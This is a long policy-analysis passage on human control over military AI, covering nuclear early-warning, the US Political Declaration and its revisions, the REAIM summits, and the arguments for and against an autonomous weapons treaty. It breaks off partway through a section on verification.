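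Petrov later explained that he had expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would only provoke retaliation. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars showed nothing, but missiles would take some minutes to rise above the radars' horizon, so at first this proved little. Petrov said he had never been certain and had thought the odds about even. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

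A little arithmetic shows why his doubt was reasonable. If *a* is the chance of an attack on a given night and *f* the chance of a false alarm, and the system detects every real attack, the chance that an alarm is real is roughly

*a* ÷ (*a* + *f*)

Suppose that *a* is 1 in 100,000 and *f* is 1 in 1,000. With these invented numbers, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. Now suppose that one real attack in a hundred would start with as few missiles as Petrov saw, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Petrov's observation then lowers the chance to about 1 in 5,000. If a second, fully independent sensor with the same rate of false alarms also reported an attack, the chance would instead rise from 1% to about 91%.

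The Soviet system was safer because Petrov knew things that the computer had not taken into account. A leader making the final decision, told only that a highly reliable warning showed five missiles on the way, would have had much less reason to doubt it. Humans also made the decision to fire when a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in 2003, but they had almost nothing to check the symbol against.

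Petrov's case counts against any rule that protects only the final decision. The Lima statement and the Senate committee's ban would both allow his job to be fully automated, as long as a person gave the launch order. The Pentagon's 2022 review and the three-government paper probably would not, because judging whether an alarm is real is clearly critical to informing the decision. However, neither the review nor the paper has legal force.

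AI may have a place in early warning, and Encode says that section 1638 allows it. Better software might have recognized the reflected sunlight. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on, so developers would have to rely on simulations and their own guesses about how a war would begin. Software that merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment is also dangerous, because the officer reading it might not notice that only one sensor had detected anything. Keeping the sensors' reports separate may do as much good as keeping a person involved.

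Petrov certainly spared his superiors and Soviet leaders from having to decide within minutes on false information. The common claim that he prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong, since his superiors could also have doubted the warning and Soviet leaders might well have waited for radar confirmation.

### Why agreement was easier here

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in each of them very few people can order their use, so a statement by two presidents can cover a meaningful share of the nuclear problem. By contrast, more than thirty countries had automatic defensive weapons in 2017, by Scharre's count, and cheap drones have spread autonomy much further since.

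Governments also have less need for speed in a nuclear war than people often assume. The Pentagon's review says that American forces are built to survive a first attack, that the country does not rely on launching while enemy missiles are in flight, and that the "most plausible scenarios" would allow time for full deliberation. Unlike a ship's crew, which may lose the ship by waiting thirty seconds, a president could wait an hour and should still have submarines able to retaliate. The exception is a surprise attack, in which a president might have only minutes. The United States keeps the ability to launch under attack, and the decision whether to do so would depend heavily on the warning system.

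The third reason is that every nuclear power would lose from an accidental war. In January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Leaders also give up very little by promising human control, since none is eager to hand over the most important power of the office. A limit on autonomous drones, by contrast, would require armed forces to give up a capability that already works in Ukraine.

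That shared interest could weaken. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has a reason to make retaliation automatic, and the Soviet Union partly did so. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in the 1980s, was reportedly designed to look for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the military command. If it could not, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a bunker, who would know little beyond what the system reported.

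### Russia and the problem of checking

Russian commanders have said that Perimeter still exists. Russia has apparently never publicly matched the American, British and French promise. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged Russia and China to match it, and China partly did so six months later in the Lima statement.

Neither the United States nor China appears to have withdrawn that statement in 2025 or 2026, or to have followed it with definitions or a treaty. Biden left office two months after making it. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The vote suggests that nuclear powers would rather write such promises themselves than have other states write them, though it doesn't cancel the American promise. The first version of the American-led Political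 Declaration, in 2023, had also included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

No outsider can check whether any of these governments keeps its word. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to verify human control they would have to examine the software in some of a state's most secret systems, and engineers could change that software after the inspectors left. Seeing an officer at a console would help little, because inspectors could not tell whether the officer was free to doubt the machine. Checks within a country are more realistic. In the 2022 defense act, Congress ordered an independent review of the safety and reliability of American nuclear weapons, command systems and attack warning.

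The promises also don't cover conventional weapons that might start a nuclear crisis. The Pentagon's review warns that new non-nuclear weapons could lead to escalation in unpredictable ways. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drones struck Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. If software, rather than Ukrainian operators, had chosen those targets, no government would have broken a promise about nuclear launch, but Russia's leaders would still have had to decide how to respond.

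## The American proposal for non-binding international standards

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and defense, advised the United States to reject a global ban on autonomous weapons and to write standards for them with its allies. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, led the commission, according to The Next Web (2021). Two years later the State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that adopted much of the commission's advice on standards.

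### The Commission's judgments

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of their final report, the NSCAI commissioners judged that armed forces could lawfully use well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons as long as a human commander or operator authorized the use. They trusted the Pentagon's procedures to produce such weapons, saw little evidence that Russia or China had equivalent procedures, and opposed a global ban.

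The commissioners wrote that once a person has authorized an attack on "a target or group of targets", the weapon can complete the later steps alone and the person is still accountable. The number of steps it completes alone should depend on how predictable the surroundings are. A weapon that spends a long time over a city may need fresh authorization more often than one that spends as long underwater or in space. They suggested building checkpoints into some missions, where the weapon could not continue until a person had reviewed its status and authorized its next actions. Directive 3000.09 is less specific and sets only general limits on time and area.

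The commissioners rejected a rule requiring a person to approve every step, partly because it might push commanders toward unguided weapons that do more harm to civilians. They also cited a study that found misidentification caused about half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan. Better recognition software could reduce such errors, though it would not have corrected the database entry for the school at Minab.

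Their trust in the Pentagon's procedures had a weaker basis. They said the directive required senior leaders to approve any autonomous weapon with lethal capabilities, which overlooks the exemptions for defensive weapons. No weapon was publicly known to have gone through the senior review, so they could not cite a bad design it had caught.

The commissioners argued that a ban might restrict weapons the United States already used, because governments had discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. They also argued that nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need access to a weapon's code at short notice, which no government was likely to allow. They wrote that commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly put pressure on countries that keep their word. They did not rule out narrower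 agreements if verification became possible, and proposed research on weapons that keep records inspectors could authenticate and spot-check.

Instead of a ban, NSCAI wanted the United States and its allies to agree on standards of practice for developing, testing and using these weapons. The drafters could start from the directive, the Pentagon's ethical principles, the Commission's list of good practices and eleven principles that the expert group in Geneva had agreed on in 2019. American officials were also to use consultations on the standards to warn allies that joining a treaty could make it harder for their forces to fight alongside American ones.

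Critics responded at once. East Asia Forum (2021) urged President Biden to ignore the advice against a ban and look for another way to keep people from handing their judgment to algorithms in war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the Commission's confidence with warnings from human rights and arms control groups that nobody could trust fully autonomous weapons to comply with the law of war. A writer for Just Security noted the Commission's fear that adversaries might interpret their existing legal obligations differently. That fear would normally be a reason to write clearer rules for everyone, and standards among allies don't apply to adversaries.

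The Commission's argument about verification was also inconsistent. It recommended that the United States, Russia and China promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It admitted that nobody could verify such promises but thought they could still be stabilizing. If so, the lack of verification is not enough by itself to rule out an agreement on autonomous weapons. The commissioners could reply that a state has more to gain from secretly fielding better autonomous weapons, which might win battles, than from secretly automating its nuclear launch orders. But an adversary that would cheat on a treaty for that reason would ignore voluntary standards too.

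### What changed between February and November 2023

The State Department announced the declaration at a summit in The Hague on February 16, 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued the directive. Depp (2024) writes in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that this first version largely restated principles from existing American policy and that no other country publicly signed it. American diplomats then negotiated a new text, which came out in November with other governments' endorsements.

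Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve points of the February version. The final text, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures followed by a list of commitments, and some of its differences from the February version are large.

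| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care and judgment | Personnel exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise "appropriate care" |
| Training | Users can make "context-informed judgments" | Users can make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and resist automation bias |
| Nuclear weapons | "Human control and involvement" in all critical actions | Not mentioned |
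| Lawful use | States take "effective steps" | States take "appropriate steps" |
| Switching a system off | States build in the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves | Deactivation is one example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Exports | Future talks should include exports of military AI | Not mentioned |

As the first row shows, the November version dropped the directive's standard. Under the February version, governments would have agreed that people should exercise appropriate levels of human judgment when developing, deploying and using military AI, including weapons. The November version used the word "judgment" only in the measure on training. A plausible explanation is that governments in Geneva were already arguing over "judgment" and "control", and more of them could endorse a neutral text.

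Depp says the nuclear clause was dropped because many governments that joined thought agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would help legitimize them. Depp considers this omission far more important than the other changes and does not mention the loss of "human judgment". But the United States, Britain and France had already made the same nuclear promise in 2022, and neither China nor Russia joined the declaration, so the clause would probably have added little. The phrase on human judgment could have been a new commitment for many of the countries that endorsed the final text.

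Other revisions strengthened the text. Defense staff must now be able to understand and audit the data, methods, design procedures and documentation behind a system. States should also consider using AI to improve the protection of civilians. Endorsing governments promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures. Depp reports that the negotiators dropped an earlier promise to keep discussing the subject, but that promise still appears among the commitments at the end of the text.

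### The ten measures and the directive

In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Pentagon officials Steene and Jenks (2023) go through the final measures one by one. Steene had helped develop the declaration. Their commentary gives the directive's senior review as an example of oversight under paragraph C and traces paragraph D to the Pentagon's ethical principle on bias. Most of the other measures also have a close American counterpart.

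| Paragraph | What states should do | Nearest American rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Have their armed forces adopt the principles | The Pentagon's adoption of its ethical principles in 2020 |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure lawful use | The directive's legal reviews |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence AI | The directive's senior review |
| D | Reduce unintended bias | Ethical principle: equitable |
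| E | Ensure appropriate care | Paragraph 1.2.b of the directive |
| F | Let defense staff audit how a system was made | Ethical principle: traceable |
| G | Train users in a system's abilities and limits | The directive's training and interface rules |
| H | Give each system well-defined uses | Ethical principle: reliable |
| I | Test systems throughout their lives | The directive's testing rules |
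| J | Provide safeguards against failure | Ethical principle: governable |

Six of the ten measures include the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". The directive uses the word too, but it also requires a senior review with written criteria. A government could claim to satisfy paragraph C of the proposal with one official and no criteria.

The declaration has no equivalent to the directive's central rule that a weapon's design must let people exercise judgment over the use of force. It also lacks the directive's limits on time and area, its distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, its rule that supervisors must be able to stop an engagement in time, and its repeat review after a major modification.

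Under the directive, for example, a loitering munition that searches for any tank of a certain model would need senior review at both stages, and its makers would have to show that it stays within the time and area its commander intends. A country that follows only the declaration would test the munition, train its operators and have a senior official oversee the program. It could then release the munition over a whole province for a day and still follow all ten measures, as long as it complied with the law of war.

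In another respect the declaration covers more than the directive, because it applies to every military use of AI, which Steene and Jenks take to include intelligence, decision support and even payroll. The declaration therefore covers targeting support systems such as Maven, which the directive probably does not cover. Under paragraph G, staff would be trained to understand Maven's limits and to avoid automation bias.

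The United States had endorsed that training measure more than two years before the war with Iran. Yet some Centcom personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, a misunderstanding that such training should prevent. No body exists to hear complaints that an endorsing state has neglected the declaration, and the text does not provide for one. Steene and Jenks also explain that paragraph F gives outsiders no right to conduct audits.

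### Who endorsed the declaration, and what happened to it

On November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the new text. Less than two weeks later, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the number at 47 later that month. It had reached 54 by the following March, but only four more states had joined by November 2024.

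More than half of the countries on the March list were European, according to Depp, though it also included Libya, Singapore and the Dominican Republic. China and Russia stayed out, and India, Pakistan and Israel had not joined at that point. Nor had Norway and the Philippines, which Depp thought the United States should make priorities. American forces might one day operate autonomous systems from the Philippines, and an ally that considers such systems unsafe may refuse to work with them.

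The State Department hosted the endorsing governments' first full meeting on March 19 and 20, 2024. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 161 people from 60 countries took part, and the endorsers planned three working groups that Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States would chair.

This process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, and the United States no longer organizes the meetings. The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the US endorsement, and it had no need to, because the declaration is not binding.

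The administration's hostility to the United Nations explains part of this. In late 2025 the United States opposed a General Assembly resolution on military AI, having supported the previous one. American diplomats wrote in their *Explanation of vote* that they would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". They also called their country the "gold standard" for military AI, citing the directive and the ethical principles. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the resolution passed in December by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joining the United States in voting against it.

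But the same American statement welcomed work with other nations on military AI "outside the UN", and the Political Declaration is work of that kind. Just Security attributes the change to a broader loss of interest in international norms. It points to the military AI strategy of January 2026, which contains Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism".

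### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), attended by governments, companies and researchers. Each summit has produced a voluntary text.

In The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a short Call to Action. Its only promise on human involvement was to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI.

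The Blueprint for Action, from the Seoul summit in September 2024, was more detailed. It provided for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. It also restored the nuclear clause that negotiators had removed from the American declaration ten months earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly 100 countries took part in the summit and that China did not sign. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that the United States signed.

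Just Security cites the nuclear clause in the Seoul document as China's main objection. Two months later, President Xi accepted the narrower Lima statement, which does not cover warning and advice as the Seoul clause does.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026. Its Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) covers targeting software more fully than either of the other two texts. It says that decision-support software should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the appropriate amount of human involvement depends on the situation, the task, the technology, and human factors "such as training and fatigue". It also recommends audit trails, incident reporting, and time for people to become familiar with a system before they use it in operations. It doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

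| Summit | Human involvement | States endorsing | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 2023 | Humans stay responsible and accountable | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Appropriate human involvement; human control in nuclear decisions | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | AI supports human judgment; the degree depends on context | 45 | No | No |

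The totals for the first two summits come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 participating states signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Others joined later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 names.

The wording on human judgment is unlikely to explain the American refusal, since the A Coruña text adopts almost all of the Pentagon's flexible view of human involvement. Delegates quoted by Dawn said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign anything jointly. China's refusal is also harder to explain than in 2024, since the nuclear clause was gone.

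Three weeks after the summit, American staffs were using Maven to prepare the first strikes on Iran. An American signature would probably not have changed what they did, because the United States had already endorsed similar language on training and automation bias in 2023.

### What the standards have changed

It is hard to find a clear example of a government adopting a new national policy because of the declaration or the summits. The policies that match them best predate them. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles in 2020, and NATO already had a principle on bias that closely resembles paragraph D. Britain published its defence AI strategy in June 2022, eight months before the first version of the declaration. Depp warned in 2024 that talks among governments that already agree amount to "simply writing down an existing norm".

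The small number of replies to a United Nations inquiry suggests that many governments have not worked out a detailed position. For a report published in June 2025, the secretary-general asked all member states for their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues count 31 states that replied, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. At least 27 of the 58 endorsers of the American declaration therefore did not reply. A government may have a policy and not describe it to the UN, but endorsers had promised to release information about what they were doing.

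After the summit in A Coruña, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that armed forces were deploying AI under "a patchwork of haphazard policies—if any". Both support voluntary standards, so they have no reason to understate what the standards have achieved.

Promises to keep nuclear weapons under human control are better evidence that a voluntary commitment can spread. In 2021 the Commission proposed that the Pentagon include such a promise in its next nuclear review, and the Pentagon did. Britain and France have made similar promises, and China has made a shorter one. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary said that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. In a report for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia wrote that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces,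 which is looser than the American wording. The Trump administration restated the American promise in its own report in May 2026.

At least one such promise has extended to rival powers and survived a change of government in Washington. But the Arms Control Association describes the consensus as "broad but loose", with no agreed definitions and no active talks among the main nuclear powers about putting it into practice. The promise is also easy to make for leaders who do not want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. Standards for conventional weapons are harder to follow, because they require testers, training time and sometimes a decision not to field a weapon.

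### Do voluntary standards help or hinder a treaty?

Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, called the declaration a crucial step toward international standards. Horowitz and Kahn argue for this approach on the grounds that armed forces want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, while UN negotiations concentrate on restrictions and move at a "glacial pace". Voluntary talks can deal with practical matters such as how to test software that changes every few weeks or how to train an officer to question a recommendation. Countries with little expertise can learn from those that have it. A voluntary text can also cover targeting software before countries agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

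Allies that fight together have a practical reason to adopt common standards. If two countries plan to fly drones in the same airspace, each needs to know how the other has tested its own. Even without a treaty, shared procedures could prevent a failure like the Patriot crew's missing identification codes in 2003. The halt to the American working groups in 2025 may therefore matter more than the lack of an American signature in A Coruña. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the summits take over some of the groups' work on training and expertise, led by countries such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain.

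Critics fear that voluntary standards will take the place of binding ones. Governments have limited time and few specialists, and a government that has endorsed a declaration can tell its voters that it has acted. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) welcomed the first version of the declaration as a positive signal but considered it an inadequate answer to the dangers of autonomous weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues, the secretary-general's 2025 report contains a related concern, that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the effort and undermine talks that include every state.

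The Commission's proposal supports this suspicion, because under it American officials would use talks on standards to discourage allies from joining a treaty. The final declaration is more neutral, since its endorsers promise to promote the measures "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere.

The endorsers' later actions suggest that the declaration did not satisfy all of them. Austria chaired a working group under it while leading the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. Finland, France and Germany endorsed the declaration in 2023, and in September 2025 they were among 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument in Geneva, though their statement left open whether it should be legally binding. Endorsing the declaration did not stop these governments from seeking more, although they might have pushed harder without it.

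Russia, which joined neither the declaration nor the A Coruña text, is a better example of what blocks a treaty. In June 2026 the UN held its first meeting on military AI in general, three days of informal talks in Geneva. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no agreement, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The United States did not attend. *AI in the Military Domain* (GCSP, 2026), an analysis from a Geneva research center, suggests that the talks could lead to a single permanent forum, but that the existing patchwork of initiatives and the great powers' reluctance would probably make that difficult.

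Abandoning voluntary standards does not seem to have made the United States more interested in a treaty, which suggests that the standards were not what had kept it away from one. In December 2025 it voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, after voting for the previous year's version. At least under this administration, the alternative to voluntary standards on conventional weapons has been national policy alone, set by a directive that the administration has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite.

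## The arguments for and against a binding treaty

The most detailed treaty proposal, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), would not ban every autonomous weapon. The ICRC, the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, has asked governments for binding rules since 2021. Its lawyers explain the proposal in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025.

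ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The rest would be legal within limits:

- The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles.
- It may operate only for a limited time and over a limited area, and may make only a limited number of strikes.
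- Nobody may use it where civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise it and switch it off in time. Otherwise it must destroy or disable itself.

The words "by nature" exclude many objects that are lawful targets only because of how they are being used. If an army borrows a civilian truck to carry soldiers, the truck is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way, whereas a tank's status is much more stable. A sensor set to detect trucks of that shape could just as easily select one carrying a fleeing family.

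According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons roughly within the proposed treaty's limits, against objects and away from civilians, with a person supervising. The treaty would mostly prevent armed forces from relaxing that practice. It would not cover software that only supports human decisions, so it would not have applied to Maven's part in the strike on the school at Minab.

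### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British campaign group. The British government had promised that weapons "will always be under human control". But its military doctrine described letting an uncrewed aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and potentially legal. Since somebody always sets some of a weapon's parameters, almost any weapon could satisfy the promise. Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* control over *individual attacks*, with at least three requirements:

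- **Information:** the operator and planners know enough about the target area, why an object has come up as a target, and what the attack will do.
- **Action:** a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

Two years later, Article 36 (2015) explained that this meant more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

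The phrase "meaningful human control" then spread without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that people could now use it to mean control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. A writer for Just Security warned that without a definition the phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Roff and Moyes, writing for Article 36, accepted that "meaningful" mainly indicated that governments still had to define the concept together.

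"Appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in Directive 3000.09, is no more precise than "meaningful human control". The two standards differ in what the person has to know and when. In the American view, the key issue is whether a machine carries out the intentions of its commander and operator, who may have formed them well before the strike. Article 36's original version of meaningful human control requires the person to have information about the particular attack.

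The term "autonomous weapon" can cover both a human-supervised gun that defends a ship against missiles and a munition that searches an area for an hour and attacks the first vehicle of a certain type.

| Standard | Missile-defense gun | Munition that hunts vehicles for an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (the directive) | Can be met; no senior review | Can be met; senior review at both stages |
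| Meaningful human control (Article 36) | Probably met | Probably not met, unless the area is very small and well watched |
| ICRC's proposed limits | Allowed if no civilians are present | Allowed only against military vehicles, with no civilians present |

The sailor who switches on the gun can see what is around the ship, and the attack is over within minutes. Article 36 acknowledged that supporters of such guns rely on the operator's understanding of the sensor and control over where and how long it works. The munition's operator has to predict much more, because a truck that was 50 kilometers away at launch and traveling at 60 kilometers an hour could be inside the search area before the hour was up. Article 36 doesn't give a maximum time, so a government could argue that a munition searching an empty desert for an hour is under meaningful control.

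A recent series of articles summarized in Just Security treats human control as many judgments that designers, commanders and operators make over a weapon's whole life. This describes modern weapons well, but it brings "control" close to the American idea of judgment, and could let a government count good design as a substitute for knowing what the weapon is about to hit.

### Weighing civilian harm

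Supporters of a treaty often start from the rule of proportionality. Their argument has three premises:

1. An attack is unlawful if its expected civilian harm is excessive compared with its expected military advantage.
2. Only a person can make that comparison.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody makes the comparison for that strike.

If all three are true, many autonomous attacks lack a judgment that the law requires. The advocacy group Article 36 defends the second premise by arguing that the comparison is a moral judgment, and that the law gets its authority from people who could break it and choose not to. This argument does not depend on a forecast about technology, which matters because British doctrine writers in 2011 expected AI capable of such judgments in less than 15 years.

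The United States rejects the third premise, arguing that a commander can weigh the harm for the whole area and period before launch. The ICRC partly agrees. It treats the attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon, so the person must assess the attack then. But it says the commander must make sure that *every* possible strike would be lawful.

Suppose a munition could find its target, a tank, in any of 50 equally likely places. In 49 of them a strike would harm no civilians, but in the other, beside an apartment building, it would kill 20. The average is 0.4 civilian deaths, which a commander might accept for destroying a tank. Under the ICRC's reading, if 20 deaths would be excessive, the commander must exclude that place or not launch. The law's use of the word "expected" gives some support to averaging. But if the commander knows about the building and can redraw the search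 area to exclude it, the average is a weak justification for leaving it in.

Proportionality is therefore a good argument for tight limits on how long and over what area an autonomous weapon can operate, but a weak one for banning a weapon that attacks warships in the open sea, where there may be no civilian harm to weigh.

### Responsibility and dignity

The accountability argument is that someone must answer for an unlawful killing, but that autonomy divides the work among commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers until no one understands or controls enough of it to be guilty. GIGA, a German research institute, calls the result an "accountability void". In *Box V* (2026), the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomes treaty language under which responsibility cannot pass to machines.

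Opponents reply that the state remains responsible and that ordinary weapons also malfunction, but neither point establishes which person is to blame. A treaty wouldn't automatically establish that either, though it could make some cases easier. If the legal limit on search time were one hour and a commander set the munition to search for six, investigators could prove a breach without showing what the commander expected the software to do.

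The objection based on dignity would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Its premises are that a person may be killed only if another person recognizes them as human and decides to kill them, and that a machine only matches sensor data to a profile. The ICRC argued in 2018, in a document excerpted by the Arms Control Association, that the loss of human agency, responsibility and dignity might rule out autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch connects such objections to the Martens Clause, an old provision under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still apply in cases that treaties don't cover.

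One objection to the dignity argument is that soldiers already kill people they cannot see. A gunner firing at map coordinates may never see the soldiers the shell hits. If that is compatible with dignity, supporters need to explain why using a sensor to select targets is worse. They could answer that the gunner chose that place at that moment, whereas software treats anyone who fits a description as a target. That answer will not persuade someone who cares mostly about the number of deaths and would accept the machine if it killed fewer people by mistake.

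The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people rests on dignity and also on the difficulty of recognizing who may lawfully be attacked, since a soldier's status can change in seconds. To a sensor, someone laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like someone about to fire it, and a wounded soldier can move in many different ways. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal reported a developer's account of a Ukrainian experiment that illustrates the problem. About two years ago, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, his team sent out ten quadcopters that searched an area and attacked whatever they found. The drones sent back no video, and nobody could recall them. Piloted drones later found what he described as a couple of dead soldiers and a truck. There is no published footage, and nobody can know whether the soldiers had tried to surrender.

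### Spread to armed groups

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons are cheap and easy to copy, so they will spread to armed groups and criminal organizations that will misuse them. It argues that a treaty would slow this spread.

Recent evidence supports the first premise. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that operators launched the drone without a radio link toward a petrol station, and that software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drones in its group carried Nvidia consumer minicomputers, which start at $249. These minicomputers are not subject to the US export controls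 on data-center chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

The same evidence weakens this argument for a treaty, because armed groups do not sign treaties and a ban on weapons would not stop sales of the minicomputers that students can buy. A treaty could still discourage states from mass-producing finished weapons that armed groups later buy or capture. Building a reliable weapon is harder than buying its computer, so discouraging production would help, but less than claimed.

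### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty argue that new rules are unnecessary because the law of war already covers every weapon and forbids the attacks people fear. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees with much of this and derives most of its proposed limits from existing law, but argues that governments disagree about what that law requires. For example, British doctrine described it as "entirely legal" for an aircraft to attack based on its own sensor data if its control system properly assessed the legal principles. The ICRC says that only people may make those assessments.

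A treaty could settle that disagreement, so the argument from existing law isn't a good reason to avoid one. Opponents have a better case against the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk serious violations, but that risk doesn't make every use illegal. The ban would also cover a future weapon that recognized surrender better than frightened soldiers do.

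### Whether autonomy protects civilians

The United States made its main argument that autonomy can protect civilians in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, an April 3, 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. The paper says that autonomy makes attacks more precise and better informed, and that such attacks harm fewer civilians. It concludes that governments should encourage the technology instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. It describes five benefits, most of which the ICRC's proposal would still allow.

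| Benefit | American example | Under ICRC's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-destruction | Anti-aircraft rounds that destroy themselves if they miss | Required for some weapons |
| Noticing civilians | AI that searches drone video | Not covered |
| Predicting harm | Software that estimates collateral damage | Not covered |
| More accurate strikes | Guided bombs, and submunitions that find armored vehicles | Guided bombs not covered; such submunitions limited |
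| Less hurried self-defense | Guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells | Allowed within limits |

The paper's best-known case is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked with hundreds of bombs over seven years before a handful of laser-guided ones destroyed it. That is good evidence for guidance, but not for letting weapons select targets, because people chose the bridge. The AI that searched drone video was an early version of Maven, which in 2026 passed on the false entry for the school at Minab. Better analysis can reveal civilians, but only if the data and the people using it are good enough.

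Evidence from Ukraine also supports the case for AI guidance more than the case for letting weapons select targets on their own. In September 2026 the country's defense ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that people still decided whether to use it. The figure doesn't measure civilian harm, but it suggests that an army can get much of the military benefit while an operator picks the target.

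The ICRC replies that in the most technologically sophisticated recent wars "we have not seen better outcomes for civilians". This doesn't refute the American premises, since nobody knows how many civilians older weapons would have killed in the same wars. Commanders with precise weapons may also use them more often.

CNA (2018), an American defense research center, recommended that governments focus more on reducing mistaken attacks and less on human control as such. That would be sensible if armed forces published comparable error rates for people and machines. Until they do, a limit on the area a weapon may search for targets is easier to write into a treaty than a limit on mistakes.

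### Cheating and inspection

One argument against a treaty is that it would restrain only honest governments. This argument depends on the premises that secret autonomous weapons would give a state a large advantage, that some rivals would cheat to gain it, and that inspectors could not catch them.

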